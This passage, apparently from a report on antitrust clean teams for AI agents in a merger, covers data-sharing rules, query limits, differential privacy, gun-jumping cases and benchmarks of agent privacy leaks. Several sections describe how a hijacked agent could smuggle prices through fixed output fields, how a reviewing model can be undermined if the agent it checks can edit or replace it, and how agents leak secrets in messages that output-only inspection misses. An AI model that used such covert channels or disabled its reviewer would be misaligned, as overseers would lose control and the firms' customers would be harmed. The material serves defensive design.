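The settlement separates two ways of using data. "Runtime operation" is the use of the software to recommend a price for a particular property. "Model training" is the earlier process of analysing data to build or adjust the models that the software uses. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes different limits for each:

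- **At runtime**, RealPage generally may not use competing landlords' non-public data. One exception covers properties with less than two years of their own records. If their owner has no comparable property, RealPage may borrow data from another owner's property in a different metropolitan area. Another allows limited use of market surveys from before September 30, 2024.
- **In training**, the data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases. Since few leases last much longer than a year, RealPage may treat data that is at least 16 months old as inactive. It may use rivals' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew.
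- **On location**, RealPage's three existing models may identify differences between states but nothing more local. New models may not identify any differences within the country.

Averaging the data does not get around these rules. Except for the old surveys, the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bars RealPage from using its software to give one landlord another's non-public data, regardless of the data's "form, aggregation, anonymization, or age".

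The settlement is less clear about data that landlords enter themselves. Its main runtime ban doesn't count such data as rivals' data, although RealPage may not pass one landlord's entries on to another. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, asked how much of this data RealPage could still use, and why that was consistent with the settlement's aims. A has the same gap if one of its managers can type B's price into the pricing agent's instructions.

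| | Former safety zone | Agri Stats | RealPage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | More than 3 months | 45 days on average, or 90 days for production decisions | 12 months for training, and no active leases |
| Minimum contributors | 5 | 3 processors in larger reports | No threshold |
| Largest contributor | 25% | 70% in larger reports | No threshold |
| Rivals' prices | Allowed if aggregated | Banned, except in the subsidiary's reports | Barred at runtime with narrow exceptions; allowed in training one model |

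Danks and colleagues conclude from the different age limits that enforcers now decide industry by industry whether data is old enough. A and B's one-year contracts show why. If renewals are evenly spread, about 88% of the prices in B's list will still apply after 45 days and 75% after three months, but almost none after twelve months. The RealPage limit therefore suits these two distributors much better than the Agri Stats limit.

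The RealPage settlement also affects who should receive a release, because its guiding principle is that firms should not set prices using insight from competitors' non-public data. An average may be suitable for a manager deciding whether to go ahead with the merger, but A's pricing agent should receive no releases. The managers who write that agent's instructions should not receive any release that could help them set prices.

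For an AI agent, runtime covers everything in the context, including any lesson the agent retrieves from memory. Training means changing the model itself. RealPage can comply with the location rule partly by removing a variable, such as the city, from a statistical model. Removing location is harder with a language model trained on emails and contracts, because addresses and local details appear throughout the text.

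### Group sizes, query limits and noise

The settlements control regular reports designed in advance. If people or agents can ask their own questions, the clean team must also guard against combinations of answers that could reveal restricted information.

A **minimum group size** prevents the simplest subtraction. If every average must include at least five firms, A cannot ask for the average of itself and B. However, a region with only three distributors gets no average, and the rule doesn't stop someone from comparing two groups that are both large enough.

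**Query limits** restrict how many questions somebody can ask, or which ones. Software could refuse to give a group's average if the group differs by only one firm from a group it has already answered for. This blocks the subtraction that gave $12, but other combinations of averages can still reveal prices. Suppose A asks for the average price of every group of four among the five distributors. Any two of these groups differ by two firms, one leaving and another joining, so the software answers all five questions. A can multiply each average by four to get the group totals. Each firm appears in four of the five groups, so adding up the group totals and dividing by four gives the total for all five firms. Subtracting each group's total from that gives the price of the firm left out, so A learns all five prices.

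A stricter limit would prevent this but would also refuse more legitimate questions. The order of questions also starts to matter, because a trivial early question can use up the allowance needed for an important later one.

**Rounding** reduces what each answer reveals. If the software rounds averages to the nearest 50 cents, $10.80 becomes $11 and $10.50 stays the same. Someone who knows the rounding rule can conclude only that the fifth firm charges between $10.75 and $15.25. Each rounded average is off by at most 25 cents. However, further questions about overlapping groups could narrow the range, and rounding doesn't guarantee a limit on how far.

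**Differential privacy**, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, provides such a guarantee by adding random noise. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of data that are identical except for one firm's price. A method *M* of producing answers is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

With *ε* = 1, changing one firm's price can make any answer at most about 2.7 times more likely. A reader who sees the answer therefore learns little about that price, even if they already know all the others. A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

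The amount of noise depends on how far one firm can move the result. Suppose all mask prices lie between $8 and $13. In an average of *n* firms, one firm can move the result by at most $5/*n*. The standard method for *ε* = 1 adds noise whose average size equals that maximum:

| Firms in the average | Average error at *ε* = 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | $2.50 |
| 5 | $1.00 |
| 500 | $0.01 |

An error of one cent is harmless, but an error of $1 makes the five-firm average almost useless when actual prices run from about $10 to $12. Setting *ε* = 10 would reduce that error to 10 cents, but it would provide little privacy protection, because changing one price could make an answer about 22,000 times more likely.

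The clean team must also choose what to protect. If B has 1,000 customers, the team could protect each customer's price and still publish B's average price with an error of about half a cent, but A shouldn't learn that average. The guarantee therefore has to cover all of B's data at once. With only two firms, the noise this requires would overwhelm most answers, so differential privacy suits a large industry survey much better than a merger.

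A and B therefore have to aggregate across products instead of firms. A single savings figure for 50 products, rounded to the nearest $100,000, hides B's cost for gloves fairly well if it is released only once. The same rounding would hide the change from $2 million to $1.95 million only if both totals rounded to the same figure. It is safer to choose the list of products before the first report and not change it.

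### When agents ask the questions

Corporate practice usually relies on people asking few questions, but companies were moving away from this even before AI agents. The Department of Justice alleges that Agri Stats let pork processors query an online system called Dataminer to see how their prices differed from the national average the previous week.

An agent can ask thousands of questions and compare all the answers, and it may recover a secret without trying to. A's integration-planning agent might request savings estimates for hundreds of combinations of products and warehouses to find the best plan. Some of those combinations will differ by only one product. With all the estimates in its context, the agent might write in its notes that B pays 50 cents less for gloves.

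Query limits should therefore apply to each owner, not to each agent. If each agent may ask 20 questions and A's orchestrator starts 50 subagents, A can ask 1,000. The clean team should also count questions from A's managers toward A's limit, since the managers and agents can share what they learn.

Noisy answers also need a shared allowance. If the software adds fresh noise each time, an agent can ask the same question 1,000 times and average the answers, which reduces an error of $1 to about 4 cents. Giving the same answer to repeated questions stops this, although the software may not recognise a reworded question. Differential privacy handles the problem by adding up the *ε* of every answer. To keep the total at 1 over 1,000 questions, the simplest method allows each question 0.001, and the average error for 500 firms rises from one cent to $10. More careful accounting can reduce this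 error, but answers still become less accurate as the number of questions grows.

Free text can also disclose confidential information alongside an approved result. For example, a model might report an approved savings figure by writing, "The merger would save $2 million, though little of it on gloves, where B already pays almost what we do." The figure is safe to release, but the explanation reveals roughly what B pays for gloves. This can happen without any bad intention, because a helpful report normally explains its conclusions.

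### Checking each release

A has three main ways to check what the clean agent sends out: restrict the output to fixed fields, have another model review it, or have a lawyer read it.

**Fixed fields** remove explanations, much like the language converter of Abdelnabi and colleagues. Suppose the only field is a savings figure between $0 and $10 million, in steps of $100,000. Each figure can take only 101 values, and ordinary software can check thousands of such figures with very little computation.

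But a faulty or hijacked agent could use the savings field to send other information, as it could with a series of yes-or-no answers. Each report has 101 possible values, so two reports can distinguish 10,201 possibilities, more than enough to convey one of B's prices to the cent within a $10 range. In the worst case, daily reports over a 30-day waiting period could convey 15 prices, while four weekly reports could convey two. A can reduce this risk by having a conventional program calculate the figure from both firms' data, so the agent never chooses what goes in the field.

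**A reviewing model** can handle free text and is fast enough to read every draft. In tests by El Yagoubi and colleagues, a model that judged meaning found about 93% of leaks. If the clean agent produces 1,000 drafts a day and one in a hundred contains a leak, about 21 leaks would get through in 30 days at that detection rate. The actual number could be higher or lower because B's documents differ from the test cases.

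A reviewer that sees only one draft at a time will also miss leaks that depend on earlier reports. It would approve both the $2 million and $1.95 million estimates, because neither is a problem alone. It needs a record of everything the clean team has released, and software that can do the arithmetic reliably should make some of the comparisons. Like a model that sorts B's documents, the reviewer belongs inside the clean team.

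**A lawyer** can judge things that neither check handles well, such as whether a new question has a proper purpose or whether the recipient also sets prices. But at 40 documents a day, which is within Pereyra's estimated range for a junior lawyer, reviewing 1,000 drafts in a day would take 25 lawyers. One lawyer reviewing them all in an eight-hour day would have less than 30 seconds for each. Lawyers would also struggle to notice that subtracting today's total from one in a report three weeks ago reveals a cost.

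Fixed fields are the only method that can handle the volume of reports machines produce without missing a predictable share of leaks or adding staff, but the number of releases still needs a cap. A's managers probably don't need 1,000 reports a day. A lawyer could approve the fields and the calculation once, then let a program release one figure a week after comparing it with every earlier release. Any free text would go to the reviewing model and then to the lawyer, who might have a few pages a week to read instead of thousands.

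The managers would lose some useful explanations and wait longer for unexpected findings. The FTC guidance also calls for a lawyer to review reports before they reach business staff, and it doesn't specify whether approving a template in advance is enough. As long as the reports are weekly, A can avoid the question by having the lawyer read each one.

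## Keeping cooperation from becoming joint control

The controls described so far limit what A's agents can learn about B. Merger law also limits who may make B's decisions. Until the deal closes, A and B may plan how to combine their businesses but may not start running them together, and A can break this rule without learning any of B's prices. The law firm alert White & Case's *Gun-jumping in M&A* advises that the seller should always keep operational control and that the parties should limit any early work on integration to planning. For A and B, the line might run like this:

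| Planning, which may start before closing | Implementation, which has to wait |
|---|---|
| Decide which warehouses the merged firm will keep | Close one of B's warehouses or move its customers to A |
| Choose an ordering system and write the software to transfer B's data | Run B's live orders on A's system |
| Design a joint sales team | Let A approve B's hiring, or divide customers between the firms |
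| Draft a letter introducing the merged firm | Negotiate with B's customers on B's behalf |

Planning still has to respect the barrier, since a plan for the sales team might reveal which customers B expects to lose.

### The right to approve a discount

In March 1999 the software company Computer Associates agreed to buy a competitor, Platinum, for $3.5 billion. Their agreement barred Platinum from offering discounts above 20% without Computer Associates' written approval. Platinum had routinely given larger discounts, sometimes up to 80%.

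As the Department of Justice described the arrangement in 2002, Platinum's sales staff had to fill in a form with the customer's name, the product, the list price and the reason for the discount. A vice president of the buyer, Computer Associates, had an office at Platinum's headquarters and approved the contract, rejected it or asked for more information. Computer Associates also controlled some of Platinum's consulting contracts and cancelled Platinum's appearance at a trade show.

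Some of Platinum's sales staff never asked for approval and instead kept their discounts below 20%, even when they would otherwise have recommended a bigger one and Platinum would probably have agreed. Counting only the rejected forms would have missed this effect.

The government treated the discount rule as an illegal agreement under section 1 of the Sherman Act, and it treated the buyer's control over Platinum as a breach of the HSR Act. The companies settled the HSR claim for $638,000, which equals the maximum daily penalty for one company at the time, $11,000, multiplied by the 58 days the violation lasted.

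The government accepted many restrictions in the same merger agreement. Platinum had to run its business in the ordinary way and needed consent to pay dividends, buy other companies, mortgage important assets or make large new investments. These terms stop a seller from damaging what the buyer has agreed to pay for. A could therefore ask B to get consent before selling its main warehouse, but not before giving a hospital a discount.

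### Customers, factories and oil wells

Merging firms can also jump the gun without a formal veto. Gemstar and TV Guide competed to supply on-screen television guides before they merged in 2000. The government alleged that they had divided up customers and agreed on prices and terms while still separate, and they settled in 2003. FTC staff cite the case to show that gun-jumping can also be evidence of an illegal agreement under section 1.

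Legends Hospitality had won a contract to run a California arena that its competitor ASM Global was managing. In a 2024 case, the government alleged that Legends, after agreeing to buy ASM, let ASM keep the arena instead of taking over. Legends paid $3.5 million, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Secures Record Gun Jumping Penalty* (2025). A's pricing agent must therefore keep competing for B's customers, even though A expects to own B soon.

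Early steps toward combining businesses can be hard to reverse. In 2014 the wood-panel maker Flakeboard settled a case over its planned purchase of mills from SierraPine. According to the government, SierraPine closed one mill during the waiting period and helped move its customers to Flakeboard. The companies later abandoned the deal, but the mill had already closed.

The most detailed recent case concerns three oil producers. In July 2021 Verdun and XCL, which were under common management, agreed to buy EP Energy for about $1.4 billion. XCL competed with EP in Utah and Verdun competed with it in Texas. The government's complaint, reproduced in the Federal Register (2025), describes several kinds of control:

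- **Production.** EP stopped work on new wells for about three weeks because XCL wanted to control their design. An EP executive warned on the day of signing that EP had already sold more oil than it would be able to deliver.
- **Customers.** XCL covered EP's shortfalls, partly from its own oil. EP's customers began asking XCL about EP's deliveries, sometimes leaving EP out of the conversation.
- **Prices.** A Verdun sales employee took contract data from the due diligence data room and suggested changes to EP's prices. EP later obtained his approval for its new contracts.
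- **Spending.** EP needed approval for any operation expected to cost more than $250,000. In practice it also asked about smaller purchases, such as gauges.

This lasted 94 days, until the companies changed their agreement. They agreed to pay about $5.6 million, which the FTC called the largest US penalty for gun-jumping. The FTC also required them to sell EP's Utah business to another buyer, so XCL did not keep the wells there.

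The complaint lists four practical signs that a buyer has taken beneficial ownership: it controls ordinary business decisions, takes on or rejects contracts, obtains competitively sensitive information, or shares in gains and losses. Only the third concerns information. Gibson Dunn notes that many of the approval rights in the case are typical of oil and gas deals, so A should not assume that a clause is safe because other buyers use it.

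The proposed judgment still lets the companies exchange sensitive information that is necessary for reasonable and customary integration planning. Antitrust lawyers must supervise the work, and a non-disclosure agreement must keep the information from employees directly responsible for marketing, pricing or selling competing products.

### Decisive influence in Europe

The test under European law is whether the buyer has gained control, defined as the possibility of exercising decisive influence over the target. Two rulings show how narrowly and how broadly this test can apply.

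The narrow reading of the ban on starting a merger too early comes from Ernst & Young's purchase of KPMG's Danish business. On the day it signed the merger agreement in November 2013, KPMG Denmark gave notice that it would leave KPMG's international network. The Danish competition authority treated this as starting the merger too early. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, because leaving the network did not help give Ernst & Young control of KPMG Denmark. *ECJ clarifies the scope of standstill obligations in merger control* (Jourdan, Lemonnier and Sahlin, 2018) explains that the ban covers only conduct that contributes to a change of control. A preparatory step may therefore be lawful even if it affects the market. The authority then conceded the case, according to the record of Sø- og Handelsretten, Denmark's maritime and commercial court.

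The Altice case shows how broad the test is. In December 2014, the telecommunications company Altice agreed to buy PT Portugal on terms that let it veto the target's pricing policies and many ordinary contracts. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that signing such terms can itself amount to carrying out the merger, even if the buyer never uses its vetoes, because the agreement already makes decisive influence possible. Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (troisième chambre)* (2023) also cites European Commission guidance that a shareholder can have control if it can block strategic decisions, even if it cannot impose its own.

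The Commission fined Altice €62.25 million for acting before clearance and the same amount for failing to notify in time. The courts upheld the first fine and reduced the second to €52.9 million, for a total of €115.15 million.

An unresolved case may show how the test applies to informal influence. The European Commission charged the media group Vivendi in July 2025 with taking over Lagardère too early, and in July 2026 added what it called significant new evidence, according to Euronext's *Vivendi hit additional EU antitrust charges over Lagardere deal* (2026). Vivendi risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. As of September, it had not yet answered the new charges, according to MLex's *Vivendi to answer latest EU gun-jumping chargesheet 'in coming weeks'* (2026). Clifford Chance's *EU General Court upholds European Commission sweeping demand for messages in Vivendi* (2026) notes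 that the decisions at issue appear to include editorial choices, programme schedules and hiring, and that what counts as decisive influence depends on the industry.

In the main American case of 2026, which is not about joint control, Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech agreed to pay $12 million over allegations that they structured a deal to avoid making an HSR filing at all, according to Jones Day's *FTC Secures $12 Million in Penalties for Alleged HSR Violation* (2026).

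### Who may instruct an agent

AI agents were not the deciding issue in any of these cases, but the US government does not accept new technology as an excuse. A Justice Department official has told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). A and B also need to know who can change or block those outputs.

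For each agent that makes competitive decisions, they should therefore list who may read its data, who may give it instructions, and who may approve or veto its actions. B's pricing agent should take instructions and approvals only from B. Some powers are easy to overlook:

- **Settings.** Anyone who can edit the agent's prompt, replace its model or switch it off can control its prices. If A hosts B's pricing agent and its administrators have these powers, the arrangement would be hard to defend under the reasoning in *Altice*, even if nobody uses them.
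- **Budgets.** An agent may need computing time or paid data to prepare a bid. If A approves each expense, it can stop B from bidding, much as XCL could hold up EP's operations.
- **Goals.** Suppose B's managers tell their agent to maximise the combined profits of A and B. The agent now has little reason to undercut A, even if A never sends it a message. This resembles the shared gains and losses in the XCL complaint.

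A human sales manager at B can recognise a suggestion from A as a competitor's opinion and ignore it, but a language model may treat it as an instruction, particularly if it arrives through a channel that normally carries tasks. A's planning agent should therefore have no route to B's pricing agent.

### When A's orchestrator must approve B's discounts

Suppose A and B connect their agents to prepare for the merger, and an engineer copies the Computer Associates rule without knowing its history. B's pricing agent must ask A's orchestrator before it gives any discount above 20%. To protect B's data, the request contains only a reference number and the words "discount above 20%", with no customer, product or price.

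*Example – A veto without a price list*

A clinic asks both firms for a quote on gloves. B's published catalogue price is $12.50 a case, and B's agent plans to offer 28% off, or $9. It sends request 512. A's orchestrator answers "no", so B's agent offers 20% off, or $10.

A's pricing agent has taken B's catalogue price from B's website, and the agent's instructions include the 20% limit. It works out that B cannot go below $10 without A's permission, so it bids $9.95. A wins the clinic's business, and the clinic pays 95 cents more per case than B wanted to charge.

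The result is as bad for the customer as the earlier leak of B's hospital price, although B's price list never left B. Confidentiality labels would not solve the problem. They might block request 512 because B's agent has read secret prices, but B's lawyers could approve its release because the message reveals so little. The labels would not block the orchestrator's answer, because it contains no secret.

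Trust labels are more useful here. B could mark every message from A as untrusted for pricing and block any quote that depends on one. B would need an exception for A's published prices, since competitors may respond to those. The simplest protection, though, is for B's own managers or orchestrator to approve B's discounts.

It would not help much if A's orchestrator approved every request, because under *Altice* the power to refuse may be enough. B's agent might also stop asking, as some of Platinum's sales staff did. If requests take an hour and customers want quotes in minutes, the agent may save a lesson such as "Offer 20%, because larger discounts take too long." The log would then show no refusals, even though B's customers had lost their larger discounts. To detect this, B should compare the agent's discounts before and after the approval rule took effect.

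A still has a legitimate interest in protecting B's value. White & Case suggests comparing any spending limit in the agreement with what the target's board had to approve before the deal, or with the target's typical investments. If B's board had to approve spending above $5 million, a similar limit for A's consent might be reasonable, though A's lawyers would have to check what it covers. A $50,000 limit would require A's consent for routine purchases such as delivery vans. Requests above the limit should go to named people on A's deal team, not to an orchestrator that also runs A's sales.

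### Permissions that change at closing

A human integration team can write a plan and set it aside, but an agent with the right tools may write a plan and carry it out in the same session. If A's planning agent writes software to transfer B's customer accounts, it might run that software on B's live system just to test it.

A and B can prevent this by giving planning and execution to separate agents. The planning agent writes the plan and tests it on a copy of the system filled with invented data. It has no credentials for B's live systems. The execution agent will receive those credentials, but not before closing.

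| Event | Planning agent | Execution agent | B's pricing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Starts work with approved information | Has no credentials | Answers only to B |
| End of the HSR waiting period | No change | No change | No change |
| Closing | Gives its plan to the merged firm's managers | Receives credentials for the steps they approve | May take instructions from the merged firm |
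| Abandonment | Stops, and loses access to B's data | Never starts | Answers only to B |

The second row is easy to get wrong. Section 1 still applies after HSR clearance, so the switch should depend on closing itself.

A timer is unsafe because deals often close late. If A and B expect to close on June 1 and the FTC sends a second request in May, an execution agent set to start on June 1 would begin months too early. An agent also should not decide for itself that the deal has closed, because it might mistake a draft press release or a "closing complete" message for proof.

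A better design requires one lawyer from each firm to sign a closing notice. Ordinary software checks the signatures and issues the credentials only if both are present. Event-based rules like those in Maris could enforce this requirement.

Managers should review the plan again before the execution agent starts, because the authorities may approve a merger only if the companies sell part of the business, as in the XCL case. If A and B must sell a warehouse to another distributor, a plan written three months earlier might still have the agent connect that warehouse to A's ordering system.

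The Ernst & Young ruling also lets B make some preparations on its own, such as giving notice on a contract that the merged firm will not need. But the agents should not handle this automatically, because a lawyer has to consider whether the step would give A power over B or weaken competition in some other way. Closing a warehouse and passing its customers to A would look much more like the Flakeboard case.

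### Cooperation without a closing date

Most agents that work together have owners who are not planning to merge. A's delivery agent might work for years with a haulage company's agent, although the two companies will never become one firm. The agents' permissions need an end point other than the closing of a merger, such as the completion of each delivery or the end of the haulage contract.

These events are weaker than a closing because the owners can keep renewing the arrangement. If A lets the haulage agent choose A's delivery times for one week and automatically renews that permission every Monday, the haulage company gains lasting control. A should make permissions expire by default and have a person review repeated renewals.

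For rivals that cooperate without merging, the rule against approving each other's discounts has no end date. It has exceptions, such as a lawful joint bid, which the Computer Associates settlement expressly allowed. Outside those exceptions, a long collaboration would not make it acceptable for an orchestrator to control both rivals' prices.

The antitrust comparison is least useful among subagents of one owner, where joint control is intended. If A's own orchestrator stops A's pricing agent from giving a 28% discount, it serves the same function as a sales director. Under *Copperweld*, A is free to arrange its own agents this way.

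Even so, some of A's subagents, such as the model that reviews the clean agent's reports, can do their jobs only if other subagents cannot direct them. If the clean agent could edit the reviewer's instructions, cut its computing budget or replace it after a refusal, the review would be worth very little. A should give those powers to someone outside both agents, such as the clean team's lawyer. Gun-jumping law provides a useful list of powers to check, but A has to decide for itself which of its agents need to be independent.

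## How often barriers leak, among people and among agents

Even a well-designed barrier will sometimes fail, and the lawyers for A and B need some idea of how often. Most of the evidence on people comes from banks, where researchers look for trades that suggest someone had information the barrier should have blocked. The evidence on agents comes from simulations in which researchers can read every message.

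### What trading records reveal

Banks are a good place to study leaks because the information is valuable and trading on it leaves a record. On the day of a merger announcement, the target's share price rises by 20% on average, according to Newswise, a distributor of research news. A bank advising the target knows about the deal beforehand, and it may also run mutual funds that could buy the shares. The barrier should keep the fund managers from finding out. Outsiders can look for leaks by checking whether the funds trade as if their managers knew about the deal.

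Massa and Rehman (2008), in *Information flows within financial conglomerates*, compared mutual funds that belonged to the same group as a lending bank with funds that did not. After a loan, the affiliated funds increased their stakes in the borrower far more than the other funds did.

That alone doesn't prove a leak, since a fund might buy shares to support the bank's customer. But Massa and Rehman also found that the affiliated funds tended to buy borrowers' shares that later did unusually well and sell those that later did badly. Supporting customers would not explain why the funds chose so well. The pattern appeared mainly in funds near the lending bank, and mostly in young, small and poorly performing fund families. Massa and Rehman conclude that the information travelled informally, for example between people who knew each other, and a locked data room would not prevent that.

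Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) found nearly the opposite in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*. They used trading records broken down by broker to test whether an investment bank's clients traded on what the bank had learned from advising on takeovers, selling new shares or making loans. Their sample covers the United States from 1997 to 2002, according to a library catalogue entry. They examined the question in several ways and found little evidence that clients traded on this information. Griffin and colleagues suggest that institutions are reluctant to use inside information in ways that somebody could trace.

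Both findings could be correct. Massa and Rehman studied funds inside the bank's own group, where a fund manager might have lunch with a lender. Griffin and colleagues studied clients and short-term trading, which is probably the easiest kind for investigators to reconstruct. Someone who hears a secret from a friend and slowly builds a holding would be more likely to show up in the first study.

*Asset Management within Commercial Banking Groups* looked at performance instead of individual trades, using equity funds from 28 countries between 2000 and 2010. Funds run by banks did worse than other funds, although the gap was smaller in the United States. Among the American funds, performance had no relation to measures of conflict with the bank's lending business. These results are only weak evidence that the barriers worked. A fund with secret information should beat its rivals, but average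 performance can hide a good trade made on a tip, because the manager can easily lose the gain on other holdings.

None of these studies gives the kind of leak rate A and B would want, because nobody knows how many secrets each bank held or how many people heard one and did nothing with it. Trading data also don't capture decisions not to trade, and price data don't capture decisions not to bid lower. If A planned to bid $9 to supply the hospital's gloves but bid $9.95 after its sales manager learned that B charges $10, A's records might show only the winning bid of $9.95.

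### The UnitedHealth firewall

Courts and regulators have to judge firewalls before anyone knows whether they will leak. *United States of America v. UnitedHealth Group Incorporated* (2022), from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, contains one of the most detailed public arguments about this. Unlike the firewall the FTC imposed on Staples, UnitedHealth's was the company's own policy, but it raised the same doubts.

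UnitedHealth Group owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest commercial health insurer in the United States, and Optum, which sells software and services to many insurers, including UnitedHealthcare's rivals. In January 2021 the group agreed to pay about $13 billion for Change Healthcare, whose network carries claims between doctors and insurers. Just over half of all commercial medical claims passed through that network, and Change had the right to reuse about half of the claims data for other purposes. A rival could use this data to learn, for example, an insurer's discounts and its rules for deciding which claims to pay.

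The government sued to stop the deal, arguing that Optum would share rivals' data, or lessons drawn from it, with UnitedHealthcare. It also argued that rival insurers would expect this and invest less in new ideas that UnitedHealthcare could copy. In May 2022 UnitedHealth issued a firewall policy for the merged business. The policy bars employees from disclosing an outside customer's sensitive data to any unit that competes with that customer, or using the data to benefit such a unit. It also requires separate storage.

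The government did not trust the policy, and the court answered its doubts one by one:

| The government's doubt | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The policy might not cover data that reached Optum through doctors or intermediaries | It covers all outside customers, and about 220 of the country's 230 insurers are customers |
| UnitedHealth could amend or repeal the policy | A general antitrust policy had been in place since 2007, and the company had strong reasons to keep both |
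| Change's contracts gave it broad rights to reuse data | Change had never read them as allowing it to give one insurer's data to another |
| Customers would never discover misuse, so it would cost UnitedHealth little | This was speculation, and about $63 billion a year in outside revenue would be at risk |
| A group seeks the highest total profit, even if one division suffers | True, but keeping rival insurers as customers might be the more profitable course |

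The last doubt rests on the idea in *Copperweld* that the divisions of a group pursue one common interest, which would give the division holding a rival's data a reason to share it. The court accepted that principle and cited *Copperweld* for it. But it concluded that the group's interest lay in protecting the data, because customers thought of Optum as a single unit and might take all their business elsewhere if one part betrayed them.

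The court also relied on Optum's past behaviour. Optum already held sensitive data from UnitedHealthcare's rivals, and the record showed no breach of the firewall. The strength of this evidence is debatable. When a lawyer asked the chief privacy officer whether an employee of the insurer had ever accessed the data of Optum's outside customers, the answer was "Not that I'm aware of." Other executives gave similar answers. Their testimony shows that they knew of no breach, but they would probably have said the same if a few employees had shared data in private conversation.

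UnitedHealth won, but the government had the burden of proving that misuse was likely and would substantially reduce competition. It did not call any rival insurer to testify against the firewall, and the employees of rivals who did testify said they would keep innovating. The ruling therefore shows only that the government failed to prove its case, not that the firewall works. ProPublica later reported that the judge had dismissed documents from the consultancy McKinsey as "mere references to data and data rights".

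The court's argument about incentives applies to only some owners of AI agents. A software company that runs pricing agents for many rival distributors is in much the same position as Optum, because it could lose all of those clients if it passed on one client's prices. A has no such customers to lose, so if its pricing agent uses B's price list, A gains sales and its only risk is legal penalties if someone finds out.

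Employees may also refuse to take part. When the judge asked what would happen if staff were told to share the data, the privacy officer predicted that "a lot of people" would quit. A company that automates the work has fewer people who could object, so it should rely less on its culture and more on controls that an outsider can check.

### Agents that work for one owner

AgentLeak, the benchmark that supplied the allowed sets described earlier, also measures how much agents leak to each other. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran its 1,000 scenarios on five models and got 4,979 usable runs. In each run, the model performed the task twice, first as a single agent and then as two agents, with a coordinator delegating part of the work to a worker.

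| Where the leak appeared | Runs with at least one leaked field |
|---|---|
| Final answer, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory, two agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |

Dividing the work among agents reduced leaks in the final answers but shifted them to the messages between agents. In 41.7% of runs, the agents leaked something to each other but the final answer was clean, so an inspector who read only the answers would have approved those runs. In one case, a scheduling agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation after sending the patient's complete medical record to the agent checking the details.

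Half of the scenarios involve no attack, and internal messages leaked in 69.3% of those runs, about the same as in the rest, so attackers were not the main cause. More likely, the leaks happened because a coordinator tends to pass on everything it knows about a task, much as a busy manager forwards a whole email thread instead of writing a new message.

The 68.8% figure is the share of runs, not messages, that contained a leak, and a run counts as a leak whether the agents expose one field or twenty. The five models are also old, all dating from 2024, and their results differ widely. Internal messages leaked data in 28.1% of runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% for Mistral Large.

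The paper's definition of a leak is also unclear. In one place it allows agents to exchange the fields a task requires, but in another it treats all sensitive data in internal messages as unauthorised. Under the second definition, a coordinator would leak data by telling the worker the name of the patient whose appointment the worker has to book. The internal leak rate was only 31% in a smaller set of tasks without attacks, which the researchers used to compare defences. They attribute a similar gap in another sample to the absence of attacks, but the 69.3% figure contradicts this. The leak rate probably depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

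### Agents that work for different owners

In the merger, A's planning agent has to exchange messages with B's agents. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) studied negotiations of this kind in 200 tasks. Each task involves three to seven agents, and each agent represents somebody with facts to share and secrets that would cause harm if they came out. The agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a proposal.

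In one task, officials and energy companies must agree on a plan for at least 400 megawatts of renewable power. One official wants a quick deal because of private information that a large project will soon increase demand. When GPT-5 played this official, it revealed the project while urging the other side to hurry, so the other side could hold out for better terms.

The researchers ran the tasks with and without instructions that named the secrets and set penalties for disclosing them. A second model then read the conversation and judged how much of each secret a reader could infer:

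| Model | Secrets revealed without instructions | Secrets revealed with instructions | Of these, revealed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

The last column gives a share of all secrets, so out of every twenty secrets, GPT-5 fully disclosed one and hinted at another four. (According to the paper's summary, GPT-5 revealed up to 35.1% despite instructions, but the detailed results show that this figure comes from the runs without instructions.) Hints can be nearly as harmful as full disclosure. If B's agent writes "we would struggle to go any lower on gloves", A learns something about B's costs even though the message contains no number.

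Park and colleagues tested pairs of agents with different owners on 100 business tasks. For example, a logistics company might have to arrange a meeting with a new partner without revealing its appointments with another client. Two GPT-5.1 agents completed the task in 76% of scenarios, followed all the privacy rules in 73%, and did both in 56%. Two Claude 4.5 Sonnet agents followed all the rules in 71% but completed the task in only 33%.

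The results also depended on which agent spoke first. When GPT-5.1 opened the conversation, the pair met both requirements in 47-60% of scenarios, whichever model was on the other side. When Llama 3.3 70B opened, the figure ranged from 6% with another Llama agent to 43% with GPT-5.1. To judge the risk, A's lawyers would therefore have to test A's agent with the kind of agent that B uses, and with each side opening the conversation.

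### Longer conversations and bad examples

*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) examined how leaks build up as two agents talk. It used 4,410 pairings of users and tasks, in which one agent contacts another for a purpose such as negotiating with a landlord. The first agent has a long list of facts about its user, only some of which the other side needs. For most models, the share of facts inappropriate to share that the agent stated in full averaged between about 1% and 4% over six turns.

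Some models leaked more in longer conversations. A small reasoning model from the Qwen family revealed about 1.6% of the facts that were inappropriate to share in one turn and 4.9% in six. The smallest Llama model's rate rose only from about 0.6% to 0.8%, and a slightly larger Qwen model's rate did not rise. Within a six-turn conversation, though, models usually leaked the most in the first one or two turns.

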